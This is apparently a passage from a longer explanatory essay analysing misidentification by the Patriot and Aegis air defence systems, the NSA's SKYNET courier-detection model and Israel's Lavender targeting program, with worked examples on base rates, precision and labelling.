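Eleven days later, on 2 April by the official dating, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq. Two batteries had mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on Central Command's investigation. Soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) says the public summary of the investigation took more than 20 months to come out. The summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet.

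Even the Hornet's flight profile is uncertain. CBS News reported that White was on a bombing run near Karbala, but in the later account he was returning to his aircraft carrier. According to a press account reposted by the AI Incident Database, Patriot operators in the same war saw spurious targets labelled as ballistic missiles. That might be relevant, but no published official finding connects it to White's death. There is therefore good evidence that the Hornet was misidentified, but little to explain why.

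The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, set up a task force to examine Patriot's performance in the war. In the public summary of its classified report, the task force called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

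During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. The task force described this as a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". The ratio compares flights with missile engagements over the whole period, not the numbers in the sky at any one moment. It does show that true targets were rare, which lowers the precision of any classifier. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on about one sortie in 20,000. But the public summary mentions only eleven targets that Patriot fired at, the nine missiles and the two friendly jets, so nearly one in five was friendly. The only one of the eleven classified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

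The task force identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. American air defence systems were much worse at sharing and matching information than people assumed, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, when people may have no time to examine each track, but was poorly suited to conditions when many friendly aircraft were flying. The task force recommended fixing the IFF, adding protections such as safe return corridors, and giving operators more oversight and control.

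### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Operators with more control can also misread good information. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The captain believed he was defending the ship against an Iranian F-14 fighter.

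The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking, displays and weapons control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its recorded data were valid. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, a judgement left to the crew.

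The F-14 label came from an operator who saw a Mode II IFF code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s and announced a possible F-14. The main Aegis system never recorded that code for the airliner. It recorded a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft also use. The operator was using a separate control unit, which received replies from a set distance and did not follow the target automatically. He had set it on the area around Bandar Abbas airfield, which civilian and military aircraft shared. The reviewing officers thought it possible that the unit had picked up a military aircraft there.

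After that, the crew's reports diverged from what Aegis recorded. The table compares the recorded altitudes with those crew members later remembered.

| Approximate distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Altitudes crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,000 ft | 8,000–9,000 ft |
| 22 | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and falling; 7,800 ft |

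The airliner was climbing steadily, but in the last minute crew members reported that it was diving towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have seen the climb on his screen. Instead he passed on his colleagues' reports, some of them shouted, and he told the inquiry that he "had no reason to doubt them".

General George Crist, who headed Central Command, favoured a psychological explanation suggested by two medical specialists. Under stress, people who are convinced they know what is happening may reject information that does not fit. The inquiry's timeline also points to a possible, more ordinary mistake, a mix-up over track numbers. The ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474 and later as 4131. Two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up 4474 again and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members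 later gave the airliner's speed as about 445 knots, when Aegis showed about 380. But the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so a mix-up would not explain the reports of 7,800 feet.

The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large display could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time. According to Fogarty, Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the threat. One officer had jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand.

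The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the system's data. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked the ship. The aircraft had also taken off from an airfield that fighters used, was heading for the Vincennes and had not answered repeated warnings. These facts also fitted an airliner whose route passed close to a sea battle. Flight profile was a proxy for intent here too, and reading it correctly would have weakened the case for firing without establishing whether the aircraft was hostile.

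Operators on a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, concluded that the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrimage flight. Their captain independently judged it no threat, partly because its path would not bring it close enough to threaten his own ship. His decision was therefore easier than Rogers's, but it shows that not everyone concluded from the available information that the aircraft was an attacking fighter.

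The finding that the airliner was climbing is strong, even though American officers were investigating their own forces and did not have its flight recorder or wreckage. Witnesses on the Sides supported the data tapes, and the finding contradicted the military's first account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had originally said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The official judgement that nobody in the Navy was culpable deserves more caution, because Crowe reviewed the inquiry and argued for that conclusion.

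### Blaming the machine or the crew

The Patriot crew in 2003 accepted the software's wrong classification, whereas the Vincennes crew in 1988 reported the opposite of the altitude data that Aegis had correctly recorded. An instruction to trust the computer would therefore have helped on the Vincennes, but it was part of the problem in Kuwait. Giving operators more control would not be enough by itself either. The Patriot crew needed other information to check the symbol against, such as a fuller picture of friendly flights. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was already on a screen, but someone needed to be explicitly assigned to check it. Crowe recommended that the ship's senior air-defence officers confirm important reports, especially any that changed the picture just as the captain was about to fire.

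It is also hard to separate machine error from human error. People wrote the broad missile criteria and left altitude off the Vincennes's large display. Crowe wanted that display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a change that would have cost little and required no better radar.

Modern forces still misidentify aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training, failed equipment and habitual miscommunication. In the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in an apparent friendly-fire incident. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives no cause, so the incident is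 not yet evidence of a classification error.

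## SKYNET: picking out couriers from phone records

In 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and used their phones like al-Qaeda's couriers. The programme, called SKYNET, used a phone's movements as a proxy for whether its user worked for al-Qaeda. A learning algorithm found its rules, unlike Patriot's rules about flight paths, which people wrote by hand.

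Couriers were worth looking for because, according to The Intercept (2015), an American news site, the CIA had used calling patterns to track one to Osama bin Laden's hiding place. The site published two sets of NSA slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (2015), dated June 2012, reports an experiment, and *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015) describes the wider programme. The slides are good evidence of what the NSA team told its colleagues, but nobody outside the agency has checked the results.

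### What the programme measured

SKYNET analysed phone metadata, which records who called whom, when, and through which mast, but not what they said. The NSA obtained these records in bulk from Pakistan's major phone companies. The overview slides show a collection of searches, many of them simple. One identified people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and the people they called on arrival. Others looked for people who often swapped SIM cards or handsets, frequently switched their phones off, or received calls without making any. The slides list "courier machine learning models" as one tool among these.

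According to the courier slides, the analysts computed 80 features, or measured characteristics, for the machine learning to use. They did this for each "selector", an identifier such as a phone number or SIM card, and scored about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. A selector does not always correspond to one person, since someone may own three SIM cards and a family may share one. One feature that stood out was the number of different masts a phone had used, because couriers travelled more than most people.

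The analysts wrote that they found matches without "call chaining", which means following calls outwards from known suspects. They were looking for different people who used their phones in similar ways. Some of the programme's other searches, however, looked for people one or two calls away from a suspect.

### Seven known couriers

To train the model, the analysts had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards that they attributed to couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calls these seven known terrorists, but the seven in the slides are pairs, and one courier could have used two of them.

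The analysts' first method averaged the couriers' features into a single profile, called a centroid, and scored every other selector by how close it was to that profile. Early tests looked promising, but the analysts reported much worse results when they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The earlier comparison had apparently been too easy.

They then used a random forest. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 40 masts last month and, if so, whether it mostly received calls. Training selects the questions that best separate couriers from everyone else. A single tree can easily learn coincidences in its examples, so a random forest builds many trees, each from a random part of the data, and combines their votes into a score.

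The analysts tested the forest by training it on six of the seven pairs and 100,000 randomly chosen selectors, then checking how highly it scored the seventh pair. They repeated this with each pair held out in turn. They assumed that none of the random selectors belonged to couriers, which is reasonable because couriers are so rare. They then set the threshold low enough to catch half the held-out couriers and counted how many random selectors also passed it.

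The table gives the main results, which are easiest to read in the copy of the *SKYNET* slides published by the American Civil Liberties Union. "Already monitored" means selectors that the NSA had under surveillance before the experiment.

| Method | False positive rate when half the couriers are missed | Already monitored, in top 500 | Already monitored, in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
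| Centroid, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with extra examples | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The extra examples came from a search of NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier". The analysts took the mobile numbers in those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. This made the labels partly circular, because the analysts selected people who travelled as couriers were expected to travel and would have left out couriers who didn't.

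### Why seven examples are too few

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, became the method's best-known critic. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, he called random forests a good algorithm but said that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and that the validation was inadequate. Popular Science quotes him as saying that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records used to train it.

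That last objection applies only if the forest was tested on the same data it was trained on. It does not apply to the couriers, because the analysts held out each pair from training before looking for it. It may apply to the random selectors, since the slides mention 100,000 for training and 100,000 for testing without making clear whether these were the same ones. If they were, the forest had already been trained to score each of them as innocent, and the false positive rates are too low.

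Ball's other objections hold even if the NSA kept its test data separate from its training data. With seven pairs, "half the couriers" means three or four. If a method finds four out of seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. Even that range assumes the seven were a random sample of all couriers, but they were the ones the NSA had identified. Leaders use couriers to avoid using phones themselves, and the most careful couriers may carry no phone. Holding out one known courier shows whether he resembles the other six, but gives very little information about couriers who escaped notice because they behaved differently.

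With 80 features to choose from, the algorithm can find many different rules that separate six phones from 100,000 others, and six examples are too few to show which rule reflects courier work. If all seven couriers worked the same route for the same commander, the random forest could learn the habits of that one network, and it would then identify the seventh courier by those habits.

The 0.008% figure is also imprecise, because it amounts to about eight false positives in a test on 100,000 selectors. A count that small varies a lot by chance, so the true number of false positives among 55 million could easily be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

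Another of the analysts' measures, the mean reciprocal rank, worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when they added the extra examples. It gives each held-out courier a score of 1 for coming first in the list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and then averages the scores. One highly ranked courier can produce a good score even if the rest are missed. If the average covers the seven held-out pairs, a single courier in second place would produce 1/14 even if the other six were thousands of places down.

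### What the rates mean for 55 million phones

If the analysts had flagged every selector above the threshold, a false positive rate of 0.18% would have meant wrongly flagging about 99,000 selectors out of 55 million. At a rate of 0.008%, it would have been about 4,400. News reports usually describe these selectors as people.

The precision also depends on how many real couriers there were, which the slides do not give. Assume there were 1,000, each with one selector, and that the forest found half of them. The earlier formula then gives:

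precision at 0.18% = 500 / (500 + 99,000) = about 0.5%

precision at 0.008% = 500 / (500 + 4,400) = about 10%

So even with the better model, nine in ten flagged selectors would belong to people who were not couriers. Other assumptions would change that proportion considerably.

| Real couriers (assumed) | Found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
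| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

A precision of 10% would be appalling for choosing whom to kill, but it might be excellent for choosing whose file to read next. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million selectors, an analyst picking at random would find one in every 55,000 tries, compared with one in every ten from the better list. Much of the argument about SKYNET is over whether the list was for choosing whom to kill or whose file to read.

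Analysts can also start at the top of the ranking and stop when they run out of time, rather than flag everyone above the threshold. The slides report that 21 of the top 500 selectors were already under surveillance, about 33 times as many as expected by chance. The team took this as a sign that it was on the right track.

It is some evidence that the ranking was not random, but it does not show that the 21 were couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and somebody described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have been among the extra training examples, since those came from the NSA's own reports. A forest would naturally give high scores to phones it had been trained to recognise. The other 479 had no such confirmation.

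### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide lists the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as "PROB" Ahmed Zaidan, apparently meaning that the analysts thought the phone was probably his. Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan was the Islamabad bureau chief of Al Jazeera, the Qatari television network. The slide gives his watch-list number, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. It ranks him first only among selectors that had visited those two cities, although later accounts sometimes describe him as the top scorer out of all 55 million.

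Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast. This work required him to travel to places where militants lived and keep in touch with people who knew them. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) noted that the data seemed to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources. In a later interview with The Intercept, *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan described journalists as "some sort of go-between" for parties that are not talking to each other.

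Couriers and reporters look alike in phone records because both are go-betweens. Both travel repeatedly between the same cities, stay overnight and meet people who are hard to reach. They differ in whom they work for and in whether they deliver the message to the organisation or publish it, but phone metadata doesn't show either. Travel is part of what couriers do, not an incidental detail like the grass behind a tank, so a larger or cleaner set of phone records would not have removed the resemblance.

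The analysts' choice of innocent examples made it even harder to tell reporters from couriers. They trained on 100,000 selectors out of 55 million, or one in 550. If Pakistan had 550 reporters who covered militant groups, the training set would have contained about one of them. The random forest had almost no chance to learn the difference, even if some feature could have shown it.

The slides do not list all 80 features or their weights, so his exact score remains unexplained. His contacts with al-Qaeda may have mattered less than most accounts suggest, since the courier model did not follow calls from known suspects. His travel alone might have been enough to produce the score.

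The Intercept points out that Zaidan seems to have had a watch-list number before SKYNET scored him, so suspicion of him probably did not begin with the programme. The NSA team presented him as an example of the method working. But if the watch-list entry was itself a mistake based on his reporting, the score did not confirm it, because both rested on the same behaviour.

There is no public evidence that Zaidan was a courier. Letters from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda saw him as a journalist it could deal with, and bin Laden worried that someone might hide a tracking chip in a journalist's belongings. The Brotherhood label is harder to judge. Jordan Daily reports that the Syrian president appointed Zaidan as media adviser in August 2025, and that analysts saw this as a possible opening to the Brotherhood or one of its former figures. Even if the label was accurate, it would not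 make him a courier or a lawful target.

### Whether a score led to a strike

In February 2016, the technology news site Ars Technica reported that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the argument: drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, and the US government had classified most of them as extremists, but flaws in the NSA's method meant those people might have been innocent.

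The conclusion does not follow from the slides. The count of deaths begins eight years before the courier experiment, whose results the analysts still called preliminary. No slide mentions a strike or describes how a score could lead to one. The overview slides call for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities. Martin Robbins made a similar objection in the Guardian, questioning whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output in targeting decisions.

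But the slides don't rule out that the scores played a part in killings. The Intercept reports that other leaked documents show the United States often identified drone targets partly from metadata and phone tracking. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", though he was speaking of metadata in general, not of this programme.

Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* takes a position between the two. It considers it unlikely that officials chose targets from such a program alone, and more likely that they used metadata as one of several sources. It argues that a score is then legally no different in kind from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong, and that what matters is how much weight people give it. It also warns that heavy use of such tools could replace the legal question of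 what a person has done with the question of whom he resembles or associates with.

Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government in 2017, saying that it had put them on its "Kill List". The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), describes this as the informal name for a list of people whom the government considers it may lawfully kill or capture. Several agencies decide together who goes on it. The judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because he had not plausibly linked SKYNET's list to the Kill List, or alleged that anyone on SKYNET's list had been the target of a strike. She ruled on his allegations before the government had to produce any evidence, so her decision does not establish that no link existed.

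She let Kareem's claim proceed because he described five narrow escapes from air attacks, not because of a SKYNET score. The Desk (2019) reported that the government then invoked the state secrets privilege to keep information about alleged military and intelligence activities out of court. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, the judge accepted this and dismissed the case. The NSA did not respond when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still used SKYNET or a variation of it.

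If analysts did treat the scores as leads, the number of mistakes that survived would depend on how good their checks were. The checks described in the overview slides included looking for common routes and meeting places, seeing who else was there at the same time, looking for shared contacts and handsets, and comparing the results with other known and suspected selectors. These steps could clear a lorry driver who met nobody of interest, but a reporter who had interviewed militants would look more suspicious after each step, because they all used the same kind of phone data as the original score. To clear him, an analyst would have had to look at other evidence, such as what he had broadcast.

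## Lavender: scoring people in Gaza

No public evidence connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike, but Israeli intelligence officers say that they bombed people in Gaza because a program called Lavender had scored them highly. Lavender rated almost every resident on how likely they were to be a militant. The Israeli military says that Lavender is only a database and that analysts must check every target themselves.

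### Two accounts of one program

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. All six spoke anonymously and had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports their claim that the army had previously bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long check of each case. After the attack, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. The list of people to find grew from a few dozen to tens of thousands, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

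Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that this was the peak and that the number "changed all the time". About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved the program for general use. From that point, the officers said, nobody had to ask why the program had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, confirming only that it was a man.

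The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave a different account in its reply to the Guardian, a British newspaper that reported on the same interviews. The IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that every strike requires its own assessment of civilian harm. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

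A longer statement, first published by the IDF (2024) and last updated in October 2026, describes the safeguards. An intelligence officer must approve any target that an analyst identifies, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Nobody may target a person solely because he is in Lavender. According to the statement, such tools make analysts better informed and less likely to make mistakes.

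Much of this is compatible with what the officers said, because the military mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. An army can require an independent examination even if its staff spend only 20 seconds on it. They directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and a public lecture by one of the military's own specialists supports the officers on this. In February 2023 Colonel Yoav, who ran the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of those already incriminated. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him as saying that the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks.

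He did not name Lavender, but Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or another that used the same technology. Fourteen months into the war, a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald cited three people who also said that Lavender scored individuals. Their accounts are useful corroboration, although the sources are anonymous and some may have also spoken to Abraham.

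### From phone records to a score

According to the officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The Post's sources said a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, gave similar examples in a 2021 book on building a "target machine". The full list of features and their weights is secret.

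Colonel Yoav outlined the procedure in his lecture, which The Jerusalem Post reported. His unit started with known groups, identified their close circle of contacts, computed features, ranked the results and set thresholds. Intelligence officers' feedback then helped improve the algorithm.

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier trains on examples of both categories, but an intelligence service has only a list of people it believes to be militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, including both civilians and militants the service has not identified. The SKYNET analysts could count everyone else as innocent because couriers were so rare. In Gaza, where the IDF says Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, the same assumption would train the program on many militants mislabelled as civilians.

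One standard way round this is to train the program to separate the listed people from everybody else, and then correct for the members missing from the list. Let *c* be the share of all members who are on the list. If the list is a random sample of members, then for people with any given set of features:

chance of being on the list = *c* × chance of being a member

Dividing the program's estimate by *c* therefore gives the chance of membership. Suppose 1,000 people share a calling pattern, 300 of them are members, and the list contains half of all members. Then 150 of the 1,000 are on the list, and 15% divided by 0.5 gives the correct answer, 30%. But intelligence services don't find members at random. If the members with this pattern are careful and the list has only 30 of them, the same calculation gives 6% instead of 30%. The program has learned to find people who resemble the militants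 Israel already knew about.

War also changes what the features indicate. Frequent moves may have been unusual in peacetime, but on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. After that, a change of address was weak evidence of anything, and a program that still gave it the old weight would have raised the scores of ordinary families. Engineers could have corrected for this, since Yoav said his unit updated its systems 150 times during the ten-day war of 2021. It is not known whether they did so for Lavender.

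### Who counted as an operative

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, and civil defence workers, whose job includes rescuing people from bombed buildings. He worried that the program would pick out other civilians who used their phones as these workers did.

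Such labels can raise the scores of people who were never labelled. Suppose the list of known operatives has 1,000 names from a population of a million, and 100 of those names belong to civil defence workers. If there are 2,000 civil defence workers in total, 5% of them are on the list, compared with 0.1% of the population. A person whose phone records show a pattern that distinguishes these workers, such as calls to the same dispatch office, is then 50 times as likely as average to be on the list. The program will raise the scores of all 2,000 workers, including the 1,900 whom nobody had labelled. Officers' feedback would correct this only if the officers regarded flagging a civil defence worker as a mistake.

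The same definition affects the 90% figure, which is a precision and so depends on who counts as a correct match. In a hypothetical check of 300 names, staff confirm 270 as affiliated with Hamas, but 60 of those 270 are police or civil defence workers.

| Definition used in the check | Names that meet it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with Hamas in any role | 270 of 300 | 90% |
| Member of the military wing | 210 of 300 | 70% |

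The program's output is identical in both rows. The 60 is invented because nobody has published the real breakdown, and the true number could be much lower or higher. Abraham uses both definitions in his article. He first writes that the check measured affiliation with Hamas, and later that 10% of the targets were known not to belong to the military wing. If the check used the broad definition, the second statement understates the error.

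The narrow definition is the relevant one under the IDF's own account of the law. The IDF has stated that a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly participates in hostilities. Working in a Hamas-run ministry meets neither condition, though someone who works there might also be a fighter.

Sampling error is a smaller problem, because with 270 correct names out of 300, the true share could plausibly lie between 86% and 93%. The officers gave no comparable figure for the older, slower method, so the check doesn't show whether Lavender made more mistakes than human analysts would have with the same definition.

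### Moving the cut-off

To turn scores into a list of names, someone has to choose a cut-off. B. told Abraham that officers were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that on days when they ran out, they lowered the cut-off for attacks. At times the army defined an operative more broadly, and the program began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

Lowering a cut-off adds the people the program is less sure about. The figures below are hypothetical.

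| Cut-off | Names on the list | Militants | Others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 80 | 15,000 | 10,500 | 4,500 | 70% |
| 70 | 35,000 | 15,500 | 19,500 | 44% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 more than doubles the number of militants found, but it produces nine times as many wrong names. Lowering it another step adds 20,000 names, only a quarter of them militants. A commander who looks only at the number of militants found will see an improvement at each step. As with SKYNET, the low base rate makes the problem worse.

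Precision measured at one cut-off is therefore a poor guide to precision at another. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish summary of a later +972 article, equates the one-in-ten error rate with about 3,700 people out of the 37,000. This calculation is valid only if the staff drew their sample from the 37,000 or from a list with the same precision. In the table, applying the 90% figure to the longest list would predict 3,500 wrong names, but the list contains 19,500. Lavender's precision may vary much less with the cut-off than precision does in the table, but 3,700 is a guess without the cut-off used for the sample.

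### Phones, homes and families

Even an accurate profile of a militant can be attached to the wrong man. Lavender's data came largely from devices, and people in Gaza often changed phones during the war, gave them to relatives or lost them. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked people who used an operative's old phone or shared an operative's name and nickname. According to B., most of its mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. B. checked only that the target was male, which could not catch this error because the new user was male too.

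Membership can also change. The Post's sources described custom facial recognition that compared photographs of people at home with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but they couldn't show whether someone was still active in Hamas, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed it.

To find people on the list, the army used tracking programs, including one it called "Where's Daddy?". The officers said these programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. The organization considers phone location too imprecise to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. The officers also said that, because nobody had checked again in real time, some strikes hit houses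 the target had already left.

When the tracking worked, it found the man when and where his family was most likely to be with him. One officer, A., told Abraham that a house might contain one Hamas member and ten civilians, usually women and children. According to United Nations figures in the same article, 6,120 of those killed in the first month, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. These figures fit the officers' description of strikes on homes, but they cannot show which of those homes Lavender had helped to select.

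Another system, which the military calls Habsora, or the Gospel, proposed buildings. The military says that it combines data from many sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate. According to the Post's sources, its image recognition searched satellite photographs for small changes in the ground and for a fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging, and did a week's work in half an hour. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day. In a November 2023 statement, quoted in a New Yorker article held by the AI Incident Database, the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military says that the Gospel also reduced civilian casualties, while critics call it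 unproven. The system's speed is not evidence that a building was a lawful target, and Human Rights Watch notes that, according to media reports, its target categories included militants' family homes and civilian "power targets" struck to put pressure on Hamas.

### Mistakes and permissions

How many bystanders may be killed along with a correctly identified target is a policy decision, separate from classification errors such as a wrong name on a list. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, without assessing each case separately. B. said the limit fell to five for a time and then rose again. The officers said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. The military says it assesses each strike individually and never attacks when the expected harm is excessive.

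Other accounts support the officers' figures. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, told the Post that the limit was about 15 civilians for a low-level member, and the New York Times reported 20. These limits were a sharp increase. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, said that in 2014 the acceptable number was one civilian for a high-level target.

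Suppose 100 strikes on homes each kill one marked man and five civilians who live with him. If the list is 90% accurate, ten of the marked men are also civilians, and 510 civilians die. A perfect classifier would have prevented ten of the strikes and saved 60 civilians. The other 450 would still have died because they were at home with a real militant. If the list were 70% accurate, errors would account for 180 of 530 civilian deaths. The quality of the classifier matters in both cases, but most of the deaths result from the decision to bomb occupied homes.

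People also chose the weapons. Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive bombs, and so destroyed whole houses. The IDF replied that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that its aircraft calculate where to release the rest so that they hit with high precision.

The length of reviews seems to have varied. The widely cited figure of 20 seconds comes from B.'s description of his own work, while the Post reported that vetting a target proposed by Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. It also reported that the army relaxed its standards at the start of the war, requiring analysts to have one piece of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction instead of two. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without any confirmation,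 and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. People tend to trust a machine's output too readily, and by these accounts superiors had also told reviewers to trust it.

Some officers defended these choices. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that checking a junior militant was not worth an officer's time in a war. B.'s point reasonably compares two ways of choosing a target under stress, but it doesn't justify dropping the check, because the army could have used the scores to decide whom to investigate first, much as it says it does.

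However, the software and the policy aren't entirely separate. An army that has to investigate each man by hand cannot bomb thousands of junior militants in their homes within weeks, whatever its commanders would allow. Lavender made the new policy possible, and the demand for targets then pushed the cut-off down. That demand may have come from the prime minister. According to TRT Haber's summary, Benjamin Netanyahu asked 48 hours into the war why the military had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and told it to bomb with whatever it had. If he did say this, the demand for more targets came before the army approved Lavender for general use.

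### What later evidence adds

Nobody has published records that match Lavender scores to strikes, so the number of people who died because of a score is unknown. The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war, but others said that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza, everyone Lavender had marked was added to the tracking systems. Depending on who is right, Lavender's lists led to either a large part of the early bombing or rather little of it.

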